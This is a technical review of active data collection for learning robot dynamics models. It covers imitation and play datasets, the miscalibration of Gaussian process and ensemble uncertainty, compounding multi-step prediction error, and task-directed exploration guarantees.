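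AIM raised joint recall by 69% on the imitation policy, whose behavior resembles the demonstrations. On the other two tests, it matched the same number of recovery episodes. A model trained on only 3,000 recovery episodes beat the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes on all three tests, so mixing random movement into expert behavior solved much of the problem. Adding the AIM episodes to the recovery set raised its score on the imitation policy from 0.266 to 0.361 and left its scores on the other two tests about the same.

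The low score for prediction error is weaker evidence than it looks. The drop from 0.203 to 0.186 is small, and the 95% intervals overlap. Those intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because only one model was trained per dataset. The method's reward covered only surprises about the block's position. On the imitation policy, the method improved recall for the block from 0.322 to 0.393, almost as much as AIM (0.403). Its joint recall fell because its predictions of the arm, which the reward did not cover, got worse.

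The methods differ in more than their rewards. The prediction-error agent and three agents rewarded for varied skills learned with soft actor-critic from the simulator's state, while AIM learned from images and stayed near the demonstrations. That constraint may matter more than the reward. Removing the action terms from AIM's reward still left joint recall on the imitation policy at 0.344, and removing the state terms instead left it at 0.340. Collecting all 500 episodes with the first version of the reward, without refitting it, gave 0.379.

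None of the baselines used ensemble disagreement. Bateman and colleagues cite Plan2Explore and the disagreement method of Pathak and colleagues but test neither, so their results don't show whether AIM would beat an agent guided by epistemic uncertainty.

### Varied play on a real robot

The groups above worked in simulation. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected data on a physical robot arm and decided against an uncertainty reward, which they call ideal in theory but found hard to build into a reliable system. Uncertainty estimates from a changing video model can make the robot's behavior unstable. The model would also need frequent updates, and its exploration signal could drift, making the robot harder to monitor and keep safe. Training their full model took two days on eight GPUs, so refitting it after each episode was impractical.

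In their system, a vision-language model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and a general-purpose robot policy attempts it. The researchers use oddly worded instructions to make the policy behave less predictably, which produces more varied contact with the objects. The robot can run for up to eight hours without supervision, and they collected 30 hours of data in total.

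They compared six hours of this play with six hours of human demonstrations. Robot play reduced the model's error, on a standard measure of how different two images look, from 0.080 to 0.066 for missed grasps and from 0.090 to 0.077 for sliding objects. The error barely changed for successful attempts (0.084 against 0.082), which demonstrations already cover well. Thirty hours of play improved most categories further.

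This is good evidence for varied interaction over demonstrations, but Yin and colleagues compared play only with human-collected data. They report no results for an uncertainty reward or random actions. They acknowledge that their method collects redundant episodes and suggest that future work could target high-uncertainty transitions.

### How far to trust uncertainty as the guide

There is some evidence that active collection helps, but it is limited. Guided by a residual computed from one network, Hansen and Wang's agent collected more useful data than random actions did, and Liu and colleagues' uncertainty baseline produced lower errors than RND on all six robot tasks. The evidence against is mostly indirect. Poor rankings are a good reason to look for a better signal, but they can still be useful. The objections from the robot experiments concern engineering, and would be weaker if updating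 a large model took little compute or if a collection policy could run safely on a slightly outdated estimate.

Using uncertainty to guide exploration is harder at this scale because there is much more to explore. An agent can sensibly try to explore everything on a pendulum, which has two state variables, but the simulator describes Push-T with 31 numbers. Dividing the range of each in half gives 2.1 billion combinations. Even if the robot can reach only a tiny fraction of them, 500 episodes can't cover them, and an agent that pursues uncertainty alone doesn't favor the states that later tasks will visit. Bateman and colleagues suspect that broad exploration leaves isolated "islands" of data that a model can't connect to the rest. Yin and colleagues saw something similar when they used their models to predict the performance of 18 robot policies. The model trained on human play did worst,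 and they suggest that varied data can hurt when it doesn't resemble what the policies do.

This could explain why uncertainty looked better in Liu and colleagues' tests, where every candidate came from a policy attempting a relevant task and uncertainty was only used to choose among them. The demonstrations in AIM and the language instructions in PlayWorld also keep the robot near useful behavior. Hansen and Wang's curious agent had no such restriction and still beat random collection, but it did not match the expert.

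## Can the estimated uncertainty shrink while the model is still wrong?

Yes. When a Gaussian process's hyperparameters are fixed, its variance doesn't depend on the observed values, so it falls just as fast whether or not the observations fit the model. An ensemble's disagreement does depend on the observed values, but its networks can make similar predictions for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

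### A Gaussian process that is certain and wrong

Suppose a learner measures a function at 0 and at 1, and reads 0 both times. The noise variance is 0.01 and the prior variance is 1. The true function is sin(πx), which is 0 at both points but 1 at 0.5. Because the data contain only zeros, the model predicts 0 everywhere for any kernel, so its error at 0.5 is 1.

With a squared exponential kernel, the variance at the midpoint is

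v(0.5) = 1 − 2c² / (1.01 + b)

where c is the kernel value between the midpoint and either end, and b is the kernel value between the two ends.

| Length-scale | c | b | Standard deviation at 0.5 | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.249 | 0.004 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.607 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 14 |

With a length-scale of 0.3, the standard deviation in the middle is almost as large as before any data, so an error of 1 would not be surprising. Setting the length-scale to 10 means assuming that the function barely changes over a distance of 1, so two readings at the ends also determine the value in the middle.

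Refitting the length-scale to the data, which is common practice, makes matters worse. The two zeros are 5.8 times as likely under a length-scale of 10 as under 0.3, because a long length-scale implies that neighbouring readings will be similar, and these two are identical. With a third reading of 1 at the midpoint, the data would instead be about four trillion times as likely under 0.3 as under 10.

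With a length-scale of 10, the standard deviation is 0.08 at the ends and 0.07 in the middle, so a learner that can measure anywhere between 0 and 1, and always measures where the variance is largest, goes back to the ends. It takes about 3,200 measurements there before the middle becomes the most uncertain place. By then the standard deviation in the middle is 0.0025, but the error there is still about 1. With a length-scale of 0.3, the learner measures the middle on its first try.

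### When the kernel or its norm bound is wrong

The guarantees for OPAX require a calibrated model. A Gaussian process is calibrated if its kernel is right and the kernel norm of f is at most a known number B. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) contains the theorem that, without noise, the standard deviation at an input equals the largest error there for any function of kernel norm 1. The error for f is therefore at most its kernel norm times the standard deviation.

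In the example without noise, the standard deviation at the midpoint is 0.00177 with a length-scale of 10. Under that kernel, every function that passes through 0, 1 and 0 at the three points has a norm of at least 566, and 566 × 0.00177 ≈ 1, the actual error. With a length-scale of 0.3, a norm of 1.07 is enough. A modeller who chose a length-scale of 10 and set B to 1 or 2 would have a B several hundred times too small, and could not tell from the two readings.

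Choosing B is difficult. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes the problem as largely unsolved and says it is unclear how to check a bound against data. Engineers often multiply the standard deviation by a constant instead, as Sukhija and colleagues do in their experiments. Newer bounds, such as those in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), are tighter or allow other kinds of noise, but they still need a known kernel and a known B.

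How much damage a wrong kernel does depends on the direction of the mistake, as Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, found. Their confidence band has a width of β standard deviations on each side of the mean, with

β = B + R √( ln det(K + λI) − 2 ln δ )

where R bounds the noise, K holds the kernel values among the inputs, λ is the noise variance in the model or 1, whichever is larger, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. They prove that the band stays valid if the assumed length-scale is shorter than the true one. A short length-scale allows for more complicated functions, so the model claims less than it could.

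That result needs a correction. Shortening the length-scale can raise a function's norm by a factor of up to

(true length-scale / assumed length-scale)^(D/2)

for D inputs, so B should grow by the same factor. For a pendulum model with half the true length-scale, the factor is 2.8. For the 62 inputs of the robot arm with four blocks, it is about two billion.

Fiedler and colleagues tested assumed length-scales that were too short and too long, using 50 random functions on the interval from −1 to 1. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 50 noisy readings and counted how often the function left the band anywhere. When the true length-scale was 0.5 and the assumed one 0.2, it never did. When they swapped the two, the failure rate exceeded δ for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1, 6 at 0.01, 12 at 0.001 and 13 at 0.0001. More functions exceeded the allowed rate at smaller δ because β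 grows only slowly as δ shrinks, from 3.88 to 4.64 over this range, while the error from a wrong kernel doesn't depend on δ.

The failures also depended on how the test functions were generated. No violations appeared when the functions were weighted sums of a few kernel bumps. An invalid band can therefore look valid if it is tested only on such functions.

The proposed remedy is a wider band that allows for a known maximum difference between the assumed kernel and the true one. This band contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95. In the plotted example, the true function has norm 2, so its values lie between −2 and 2, and a band that wide is too wide to be useful.

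Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, put the mistake in the function instead of the kernel. They assume that f is within ε, at every input, of some function with norm at most B. After t observations, they add

ε √t · s(z) / √λ

to the half-width of the band, where s is the model's standard deviation and λ its noise variance. If all t observations are at one input, s is about √(λ/t) and the extra term is ε, however many more observations follow. If the learner always measures at the most uncertain input, the averaging bound from the section on rates limits the extra term to about ε√(2γ), where γ is the maximum information gain. The band stops shrinking at a floor set by how wrong the assumptions are.

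In the example with a length-scale of 10 and B = 1, the model's best approximation of sin(πx) is nearly a constant 0.5, so ε is 0.5. The extra term at the midpoint is also 0.5. The band covers the approximating function, which can be 0.5 away from f, so the band and this gap together reach the true value of 1.

This correction requires ε, which a learner normally doesn't know. Bogunovic and Krause have a second algorithm for that case, which looks for the input where a function is largest. It works in phases that double in length. In each phase it starts from the prior, measures repeatedly at the most uncertain input, and then discards inputs that the ordinary confidence bounds rule out. Those bounds may be invalid, so the algorithm may discard the best input, but Bogunovic and Krause prove that a nearly best one remains. The algorithm doesn't estimate ε, so it provides no valid error band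 for a dynamics model.

### Ensembles that agree before they have learned much

An ensemble has no kernel to misspecify, but its disagreement can also be too small. Two papers from 2024 tested this on image classification, with networks that were small even for the time. Both measure uncertainty by the expected information gain, as MAX does in theory. They are evidence that the failure happens, but they don't measure how often it affects dynamics models today.

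Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Uncertainty on test images rose as the training set grew to a thousand images, then fell as it grew further. Below a thousand training images, uncertainty was also about the same for test images that the ensemble classified correctly and those it got wrong, so it gave almost no information about whether a prediction was correct.

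A likely reason is that a network trained on very little data gives every class a similar probability. Ten such networks agree almost perfectly, although none can classify anything. Networks that predict changes in a pendulum's state could also agree while being wrong if they all start out predicting roughly no change.

They also took ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which should look unfamiliar. Ensembles of large networks trained on little data, and of small networks trained on a lot, were less uncertain about the house numbers than about new CIFAR-10 images. An agent that sought out the images its ensemble disagreed about most would have chosen the familiar ones.

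In a second paper, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, checked two trends more systematically. Uncertainty should fall with more data, and it should rise with a larger network, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. For Bayesian linear regression with k uncorrelated features and n observations, they give the uncertainty as

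k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

where σ₀² is the prior variance of each coefficient and σ² the noise variance. This grows with k and shrinks with n.

Each ensemble had ten networks with two hidden layers, whose sizes ranged from 128 and 64 neurons to 2,048 and 1,024. Each larger training set contained all the smaller ones. The table gives the share of steps from one size to the next in which the uncertainty changed in the expected direction.

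| Images | Uncertainty fell with more data | Uncertainty rose with a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 42% | 15% |

Disagreement almost always fell as the network grew, the opposite of the expected trend. An engineer who enlarges a model between rounds of exploration could see disagreement drop without any new data and mistake this for progress.

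Fellaji and colleagues prove that, with exact Bayesian inference and independent samples, this measure of uncertainty can't rise on average as data accumulate. The expected fall from each new observation equals the information it carries about the test observation, which is never negative. They conclude that ensembles approximate the exact calculation badly, but leave open why ensemble members agree more when the networks are larger.

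### What the disagreement measures

Ensemble members can differ because they trained on different data or because training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples. Jain and Bates (2025) separated these two sources in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They randomly reweighted each training set several times to imitate drawing new datasets, and trained a full ensemble on each version. Differences within an ensemble come from the randomness in training, and differences between the ensembles' averaged predictions come from the data.

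| Task | Uncertainty from the data, relative to training randomness |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 0.11 |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | 0.30 |
| News articles, 120,000 texts | 0.37 |
| Skin lesions, 900 photographs | 0.66 |

Training randomness was the larger source of uncertainty in all four tasks. An ordinary ensemble, whose members all train on the same data, measured this part well. Its estimates were on average 84% to 98% of its size, and the rank correlation was at least 0.94. Jain and Bates take this to justify using ensembles, which capture most of the total uncertainty.

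The result is less reassuring for exploration. Suppose M networks train on the same data. Averaging over members and repeated runs, the variance of the ensemble's mean prediction is

(variance from training randomness) / M + (variance from the data)

and its squared error also includes the square of any bias, meaning an error that all the networks share. The members' spread estimates the first variance without dividing it by M, and it leaves out the other two terms. It can therefore be too large where training is erratic and too small where the networks all make the same mistake. Resampling the data for each member, as Pathak and colleagues do, adds part of the missing variance but none of the bias.

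Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, show the second problem in a regression task, which is closer to learning dynamics. They trained ten networks on 200 noisy readings of a polynomial. The 95% interval computed from the ensemble's spread contained the true polynomial in under 60% of test cases. All ten networks had fitted the same readings, so they probably shared many errors.

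The ensemble's total uncertainty, which includes the estimated noise, looked almost perfect in the same test because the noise was large enough to hide the mistake in the epistemic part. The model would have passed a check on whether new readings fall inside the predicted range.

### Would the true uncertainty choose better data?

These results suggest that better estimates would lead to better data. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that idea in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, using datasets in which several people had labelled each image. They treated the distribution of those labels as the truth and computed the model's regret on each image, which is its expected loss minus the loss of the best possible prediction. For an exact Bayesian model scored by log loss, expected regret equals expected information gain, so regret is a natural definition of true epistemic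 uncertainty.

They then let the model choose new labels by its true regret and compared this with random choice. Across five image-classification datasets where the regret ranked uncertainty methods reproducibly, the median change in accuracy, averaged over the labelling rounds, was −0.2% when the networks trained on the full distribution of answers and −4.0% when they trained on one answer per image. When the task was to judge people's ages from photographs, choosing by true regret beat random choice, cutting the error by 2.8% and 7.5%. In both kinds of task, choosing by standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, generally gave better labels than choosing by true regret.

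Regret measures how wrong the model is at one input, while the value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions across all inputs. An unusual image may have a large regret, but labeling it may not improve predictions on any others. Regret also includes errors that remain because the network can't represent the true function or training didn't find it, and more labels may not remove those errors.

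Uncertainty estimates that track regret well also weren't necessarily good for choosing data. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well they identified regret and by how well they selected labels. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 on one dataset and −0.08 on the age task, with a median of −0.06 on the other five.

The experiment involved no dynamics, and the model chose images from a fixed pool instead of having to steer toward them. Still, it weakens the assumption that an agent only needs to know accurately where its errors are. An agent learning dynamics should prefer states whose data improve predictions across all the states it can reach. Information gain over a whole trajectory partly captures this for a Gaussian process, through the kernel, but a sum of separate rewards for each step doesn't.

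### Repairs

For neural networks, Sukhija and colleagues point to recalibration and report that it works very well in practice. The modeller compares predictions with held-out data and adjusts the stated uncertainty to match the observed errors. For example, if 95% intervals contain only 80% of the held-out readings, the modeller multiplies every standard deviation by a constant so that the intervals contain 95%.

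Recalibration can only correct errors that show up in the data used for it. In the sine example with a length-scale of 10, new readings at 0 and 1 would agree with the model, so recalibration would leave the standard deviation unchanged, even though it is too small by a factor of 14 at the midpoint. Fellaji and colleagues note that temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration for classifiers, works well on data like the training data but falls short when the data shift. This limitation matters for exploration, which deliberately collects data unlike the data the model was trained on.

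Multiplying every variance by the same factor also doesn't change where an agent goes if its reward is the ensemble's variance and its planner uses the mean prediction, because the ranking of trajectories stays the same. It can affect an optimistic planner, because a larger variance lets it plan with transitions further from the mean.

Hoffmann and Elster's repair is more selective. It treats the weights in each network's last layer as uncertain and adds the resulting variance to the spread. In the polynomial test, the new interval covered the whole function, though somewhat conservatively. In a second test, with two inputs, it covered the function in over 80% of cases in almost every setting, still short of the nominal 95%. The repair changes only the interval, so the error in the mean prediction stays the same. It had no effect on the largest of their four real datasets, which had about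 460,000 training examples. The true function for that dataset is unknown, so it is unclear whether the repair was needed there.

Fellaji and colleagues change the training instead. In their conflictual ensembles, each of ten networks slightly favors a different class. Network c minimizes

−Σ [ ln P(y | x) + 0.05 · ln P(c | x) ]

which has the same effect as adding one fake example of class c for every 20 real ones. With little data, the networks' preferences differ, so the ensemble disagrees as it should. Uncertainty fell with more data in 97% to 100% of steps and rose with network size in 96% to 100%. Accuracy was slightly higher than for ordinary ensembles on all three datasets.

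The fake examples grow in number along with the real ones, so their effect never fades. For an image whose class is certain, the formula implies that nine of the ten networks each settle at a probability of 0.952 for the right class and 0.048 for the network's own class. Disagreement stays at about 0.10 nats however much data there is, so an agent can't use zero disagreement as a sign that it has finished.

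Restoring the two trends didn't always make the uncertainty more useful. On SVHN, ordinary ensembles separated right answers from wrong ones better than ensembles with the trends restored, scoring 82.6% against 78.2%, where 50% is chance. A dynamics model has no classes for the networks to favor, and Fellaji and colleagues leave open whether the approach works for regression or for more complex networks.

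### How a wrong estimate steers the agent

An exploring agent uses its uncertainty estimate to decide what data to collect, so a mistake in the estimate also affects the data that could correct it. Where the estimate is too low, the agent doesn't sample there, and the error remains. This is why the learner in the sine example measured the ends thousands of times. Random collection has a small advantage here because its choice of data doesn't depend on the model's assumptions. A learner that drew its inputs at random between 0 and 1 would land within 0.1 of the middle about once in five tries.

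An optimistic planner doesn't solve the problem, because it considers only dynamics within the confidence band. Suppose a motor's torque drops sharply above a certain speed and the kernel is too smooth to model the drop. The band then excludes the true transitions, and the planner may keep choosing trajectories that the pendulum can't follow. The resulting data pull the model's mean towards the true dynamics along the path actually taken, so the agent may recover, but the convergence proof no longer applies.

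Where the estimated uncertainty is too high, the agent wastes data. When the networks disagree because of erratic training, the agent returns to places it has already measured, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error is drawn to noise. More data in a region usually constrains the networks and reduces this disagreement too, but the bounds based on information gain don't establish how fast.

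### Testing the model on transitions the agent did not choose

The most direct check is to compare predictions with measured transitions that the model has never trained on, from all over the reachable set. For each one, divide the squared error by the variance the model predicts for the reading:

r = (y − μ(z))² / (v(z) + σ²)

If the model is calibrated in the ordinary statistical sense, r averages about 1. In the sine example, a reading of 1 at the midpoint gives r = 67 with a length-scale of 10 and r = 1.1 with a length-scale of 0.3. Readings at 0 and 1 give unremarkable values of r with either length-scale, so whether the check works depends on where the test data are.

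A learner that holds out some of its own transitions will mostly test the model where its exploration policy went. That policy avoids the places where the estimated uncertainty is wrongly low, which are the places the test should cover. Transitions from one trajectory also make poor test data for a model trained on the rest of it, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. It is better to hold out whole trajectories and collect them with different policies, such as a person steering the system, random torques that last for several steps, or controllers for unrelated tasks. Zheng and colleagues' recordings of a soft arm reaching for 500 targets are a good example.

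In a simulator, researchers can also sample the reachable set directly, as Sukhija and colleagues did for the pendulum, and compute both the model's error and its uncertainty at each sampled transition.

Strong noise makes an overconfident model hard to detect from its prediction errors. Suppose the noise variance is 0.1, the model's variance is 0.001, and its true squared error is 0.01, ten times as large. The squared prediction error, divided by the sum of the noise variance and the model's variance, then averages only 1.09, where a calibrated model would average 1. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 1,000 test transitions. A simulator avoids this problem because it can provide the noise-free next state.

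Averages can also hide a small region where the model is badly wrong. If one test transition in a thousand has r = 67, the mean rises by only 0.07. Grouping test transitions by state-space region and by predicted uncertainty, then looking at the worst group, helps find such regions. If errors are large in a group where the estimated uncertainty is small, the model is overconfident there, and an agent that relies on the estimate is unlikely to discover this on its own.

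## What does a small uncertainty guarantee if it is correct?

A calibrated model with small uncertainty predicts the next state accurately, provided the confidence width hasn't grown too large. Its predictions fifty steps ahead can still be far off, and the guarantee doesn't cover every state or every kind of system. Many tasks don't need a model that is accurate everywhere.

If a model is calibrated, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most the confidence width β times the standard deviation s, simultaneously for all inputs and all amounts of data.

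It matters that the bound holds for all inputs at once because a planner compares many action sequences and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. It therefore tends to pick sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation. Suppose 500 plans are equally good, and the errors in their predicted scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest predicted score then looks about 3 points better than it is. A 95% bound that held for each plan separately would fail for about 25 of the 500, and the planner would probably choose one of those. A bound that holds for all inputs at once also holds for the plan the planner chooses.

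### The width grows while the uncertainty shrinks

The error bound is a product, so a small s is not enough. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a width for Gaussian processes of nearly the same form as that of Fiedler and colleagues:

β = B + √( 2I + 2 ln(d/δ) )

where I is the information gain from all the data so far, which makes β grow, and d is the number of state components. The next table applies the formula to repeated readings at one input, with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1, a kernel norm of at most B = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.05.

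| Readings | Standard deviation s | Width β | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 4.8 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 5.3 | 0.017 |

The growth hardly matters here, because even the starting width of 3.7 is nearly twice the constant of 2 that Sukhija and colleagues used for the pendulum. Their band is therefore narrower than this formula requires.

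When f is rough, the width can grow so fast that the error bound gets worse even as the standard deviation goes to zero. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 and the pendulum's three inputs, the maximum information gain grows like n^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. For a learner that can measure anywhere, the standard deviation then falls like n^(−1/8) and the width grows like n^(3/8). With 10,000 times as much data, the standard deviation is about 3 times smaller and the width about 32 times larger, so the error bound, which is their product, is about 10 times larger.

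The true error doesn't have to grow, because the width is a worst-case figure. Prajapat and colleagues also avoid part of the problem by counting a function as plausible only if it lies inside all the bands so far. The bound at an input can therefore never get worse, though in the rough case it may never improve.

### Which states and systems the guarantee covers

OPAX's convergence theorem covers only the reachable set, and Sukhija and colleagues allow only policies whose action changes at a limited rate as the state changes. This excludes a controller that switches from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other at some threshold. Episode length also limits the reachable set. In their pendulum experiment with Gaussian processes, exploration episodes lasted 100 steps and the later tasks lasted 200, so the theorem doesn't cover states that a task reaches only in its second half.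 This is probably harmless for the pendulum because its starting angles are random, but it might matter for a robot that has to walk across a room.

Safety limits narrow the scope further. Prajapat and colleagues consider a learner that must avoid crashes during a single run without resets. It executes only policies that, for every plausible f, stay within the limits and return to a known safe region. Among these, it looks for one that visits an informative state under at least one plausible f. So, as with OPAX, even a plan that doesn't reach such a state yields useful data.

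The learner provably finds, eventually, nearly every safe policy that a continuous path of safe policies connects to the ones it started with, but it may never find the others. For example, a stunt car might be safe if it stops before a gap or jumps it at full speed, but fall in at any speed in between. A learner that has to stay safe can't discover the jump by gradually speeding up.

A calibrated model at least has a large uncertainty in states that no allowed policy reaches. Hidden state and change over time are more dangerous because they violate the assumption of a fixed f with independent noise, so the uncertainty can fall to zero around a wrong prediction. Suppose a motor adds 0.20 to a pendulum's speed per step when it is cold and 0.16 when it is hot, and the model doesn't take temperature as an input. With equal data from both conditions, the model learns 0.18. In a run with a cold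 motor, every prediction is then 0.02 too low, and the errors add up to 1.0 over 50 steps. Independent noise of the same size would add up to about 0.14.

A similar failure occurs when the system changes, because the Gaussian process formula gives old and new readings equal weight. Suppose a learner has taken 10,000 readings of a quantity whose value was 1.0, and then wear changes the value to 1.5. After 100 more readings, the prediction is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.003, so the prediction is about 157 standard deviations from the true value.

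### From one step to fifty

Planning uses the model repeatedly, feeding each prediction into the next. Let ε be the largest error the model can make in one step, and eₖ the distance between the predicted and the true state after k steps with the same actions. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the true system can stretch the distance between two states. Then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ ε + L eₖ

because the model makes a new error of at most ε, and the system stretches the old one by at most L. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for systems without noise. Starting from zero error, the terms add up to

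eₖ ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

*Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) gives the sum in closed form, ε(1 − Lᵏ)/(1 − L) when L is not 1. For a one-step error of 0.01, which could come from a standard deviation of 0.002 and a width of 5, the bound is:

| Stretching per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 (contracting) | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
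| L = 1.1 (expanding) | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

In a contracting system the error bound levels off at ε/(1 − L), where old errors shrink as fast as the model adds new ones. In an expanding system it grows exponentially. Once the bound exceeds the size of the state space, as 11.6 would for many systems, it is uninformative. To keep the bound at 50 steps below 0.1 with L = 1.1, the one-step error would have to be below 0.00009. If the one-step error falls as 1/√n, going from 0.01 to 0.00009 takes more than 10,000 times as much data.

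*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that expansion is normal in chaotic systems and when robots handle objects. It proposes training a model to predict the state K steps ahead directly, which avoids feeding predictions back into the model. The paper acknowledges that this makes training harder. To predict 50 steps ahead, a direct model of the pendulum needs the starting state and all 50 torques as inputs, while a one-step model needs only three inputs.

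The exponential bound is often too pessimistic. L is the worst case over the whole state space, and most of a trajectory may pass through regions where errors grow less. Feedback can also shrink errors that would otherwise grow, as when a controller balances an upright pendulum. A planner that replans at every step needs only short predictions. Over the 20 steps that OPAX plans ahead on the pendulum, the bound for L = 1.1 is 0.57.

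The bound can also be too optimistic, because ε must bound the one-step error at the states the model predicts as well as the ones the system visits. The convergence theorem covers only states that the true system can reach. If a predicted trajectory leaves that set, the one-step error can be much larger than ε.

### OPAX's guarantee for new tasks

Sukhija and colleagues also prove a guarantee for tasks that were unknown to the agent during exploration. The guarantee assumes a Gaussian process model, Gaussian noise, and a task whose cost at each step is positive and bounded. For each policy, the planner computes the highest cost that any dynamics inside the confidence band could produce, and it picks the policy for which this worst case is lowest.

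The proof has three steps:

1. For any policy, the worst-case cost exceeds the true cost by at most a constant times T²β times the largest standard deviation along the trajectory, where T is the length of an episode.
2. The convergence theorem bounds the square of that standard deviation, so the proof takes a square root.
3. The best policy's worst-case cost is therefore close to its true cost. The chosen policy's worst-case cost is no higher than that, and its true cost is no higher than its own worst case.

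The chosen policy's cost is within a constant times ε of the best possible once the number of episodes N is large enough that

β^(3/2) · T^(11/4) · (γ_N/N)^(1/4) ≤ ε

where γ_N is the maximum information gain. The fourth root makes this very slow. Even if β and γ stayed constant, halving ε would take 16 times as many episodes. For T = 100, the horizon factor is about 316,000, and N^(1/4) doesn't cancel it until N reaches 10²².

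Because β grows like √γ, the left side is proportional to γ_N/N^(1/4), so it goes to zero only if γ_N grows more slowly than N^(1/4). For a Matérn kernel with D inputs, this requires ν > 3D/2, which is ν > 4.5 for the pendulum. With the common choice ν = 5/2, the theory guarantees that the pendulum model's uncertainty goes to zero, but not that plans made with it become nearly optimal. The squared exponential kernel satisfies the condition in any dimension.

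In their experiments, the researchers planned with the mean prediction instead of this cautious planner. The same argument seems to cover the mean, because it also lies inside the band. The excess cost would then be at most about twice as large.

### Learning only what the task needs

A model good enough for every task may be much better than a single task requires. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a task that needs a precise sequence of steps, where the agent doesn't have to understand everything that can happen after it misses an early step.

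Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, work out which errors matter. They use the same kind of model as Mania and colleagues, x′ = Aφ(x, u) + w with known features φ. The learner explores, estimates A, and then uses the controller that would be best if the estimate were exact. To leading order, the extra cost compared with the best controller is proportional to

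(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ)

where θ lists the entries of A, θ̂ is the estimate, and H contains the second derivatives of the cost with respect to the parameters used to design the controller. They call H the model-task Hessian. A large entry marks a parameter that the task depends on heavily. There is no first-order term because the best controller sits at the bottom of the cost curve, where a small change costs almost nothing.

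Suppose each measurement informs the learner about only one of k parameters, and parameter i has weight hᵢ in the cost. After nᵢ measurements of parameter i, the extra cost is proportional to the sum of hᵢ/nᵢ. For a fixed total number of measurements, it is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to √hᵢ. Compared with an even split, this cuts the extra cost tenfold if only one of ten parameters matters, and about threefold if one has a weight of 100 and nine have a weight of 1. If all the weights are equal, it makes no difference. The reduction is never more than a factor of k.

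The algorithm of Wagenmaker and colleagues repeats three steps, with twice as many episodes each time:

1. It computes H from the current estimate of A.
2. It searches for exploration policies whose data should make the weighted error as small as possible. To do this, it repeatedly turns the most useful direction for new data into a reward and trains a policy on that reward.
3. It runs those policies and fits A again.

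After N episodes, the extra cost is at most proportional to 1/N, plus a term that shrinks faster. Under some further conditions, provably no learner can do better than this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. Halving the extra cost therefore takes about twice as much data, compared with at least 16 times as much in OPAX's bound. Much of the difference comes from assuming a finite list of features is known in advance, which OPAX's bound doesn't require.

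One experiment uses a system with one state variable and ten narrow bumps in its dynamics. Each bump has an effect only when the state is within 0.1 of its centre, and the task is to hold the state at the centre of one of them. Random inputs almost never bring the state there. The method of Mania and colleagues does, but it also explores the nine bumps that don't matter for the task. Neither method found a good controller, while task-directed exploration came close to the best one.

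The gains were smaller on more realistic systems. On a simplified drone and a simulated car, task-directed exploration needed about half as many episodes as random inputs or uniform exploration with the same limit on input energy. On the drone, it reached an extra cost of 10 in fewer than 20 episodes, while the other methods needed more than 40. The drone's dynamics are linear apart from gravity, so planning can improve only the constant factor.

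*Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2024) extends the 1/N rate to models whose unknown parameters can enter nonlinearly. The learner first runs a fixed starting policy for some of its episodes to get a rough estimate. It then designs one exploration policy for the task, collects the remaining data with a mixture of the two policies, and refits the model.

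In their example, a point moves in a plane with four hidden centres that push it away when it comes close. The learner has to hold the point next to one of them, so it needs that centre's exact position. Over 100 runs, the task-directed learner had a lower extra cost than the alternatives throughout. Random inputs didn't produce the data needed near the relevant centre, and a design that weighted all parameters equally also visited the other three centres. The researchers plot the costs but don't state a speed-up.

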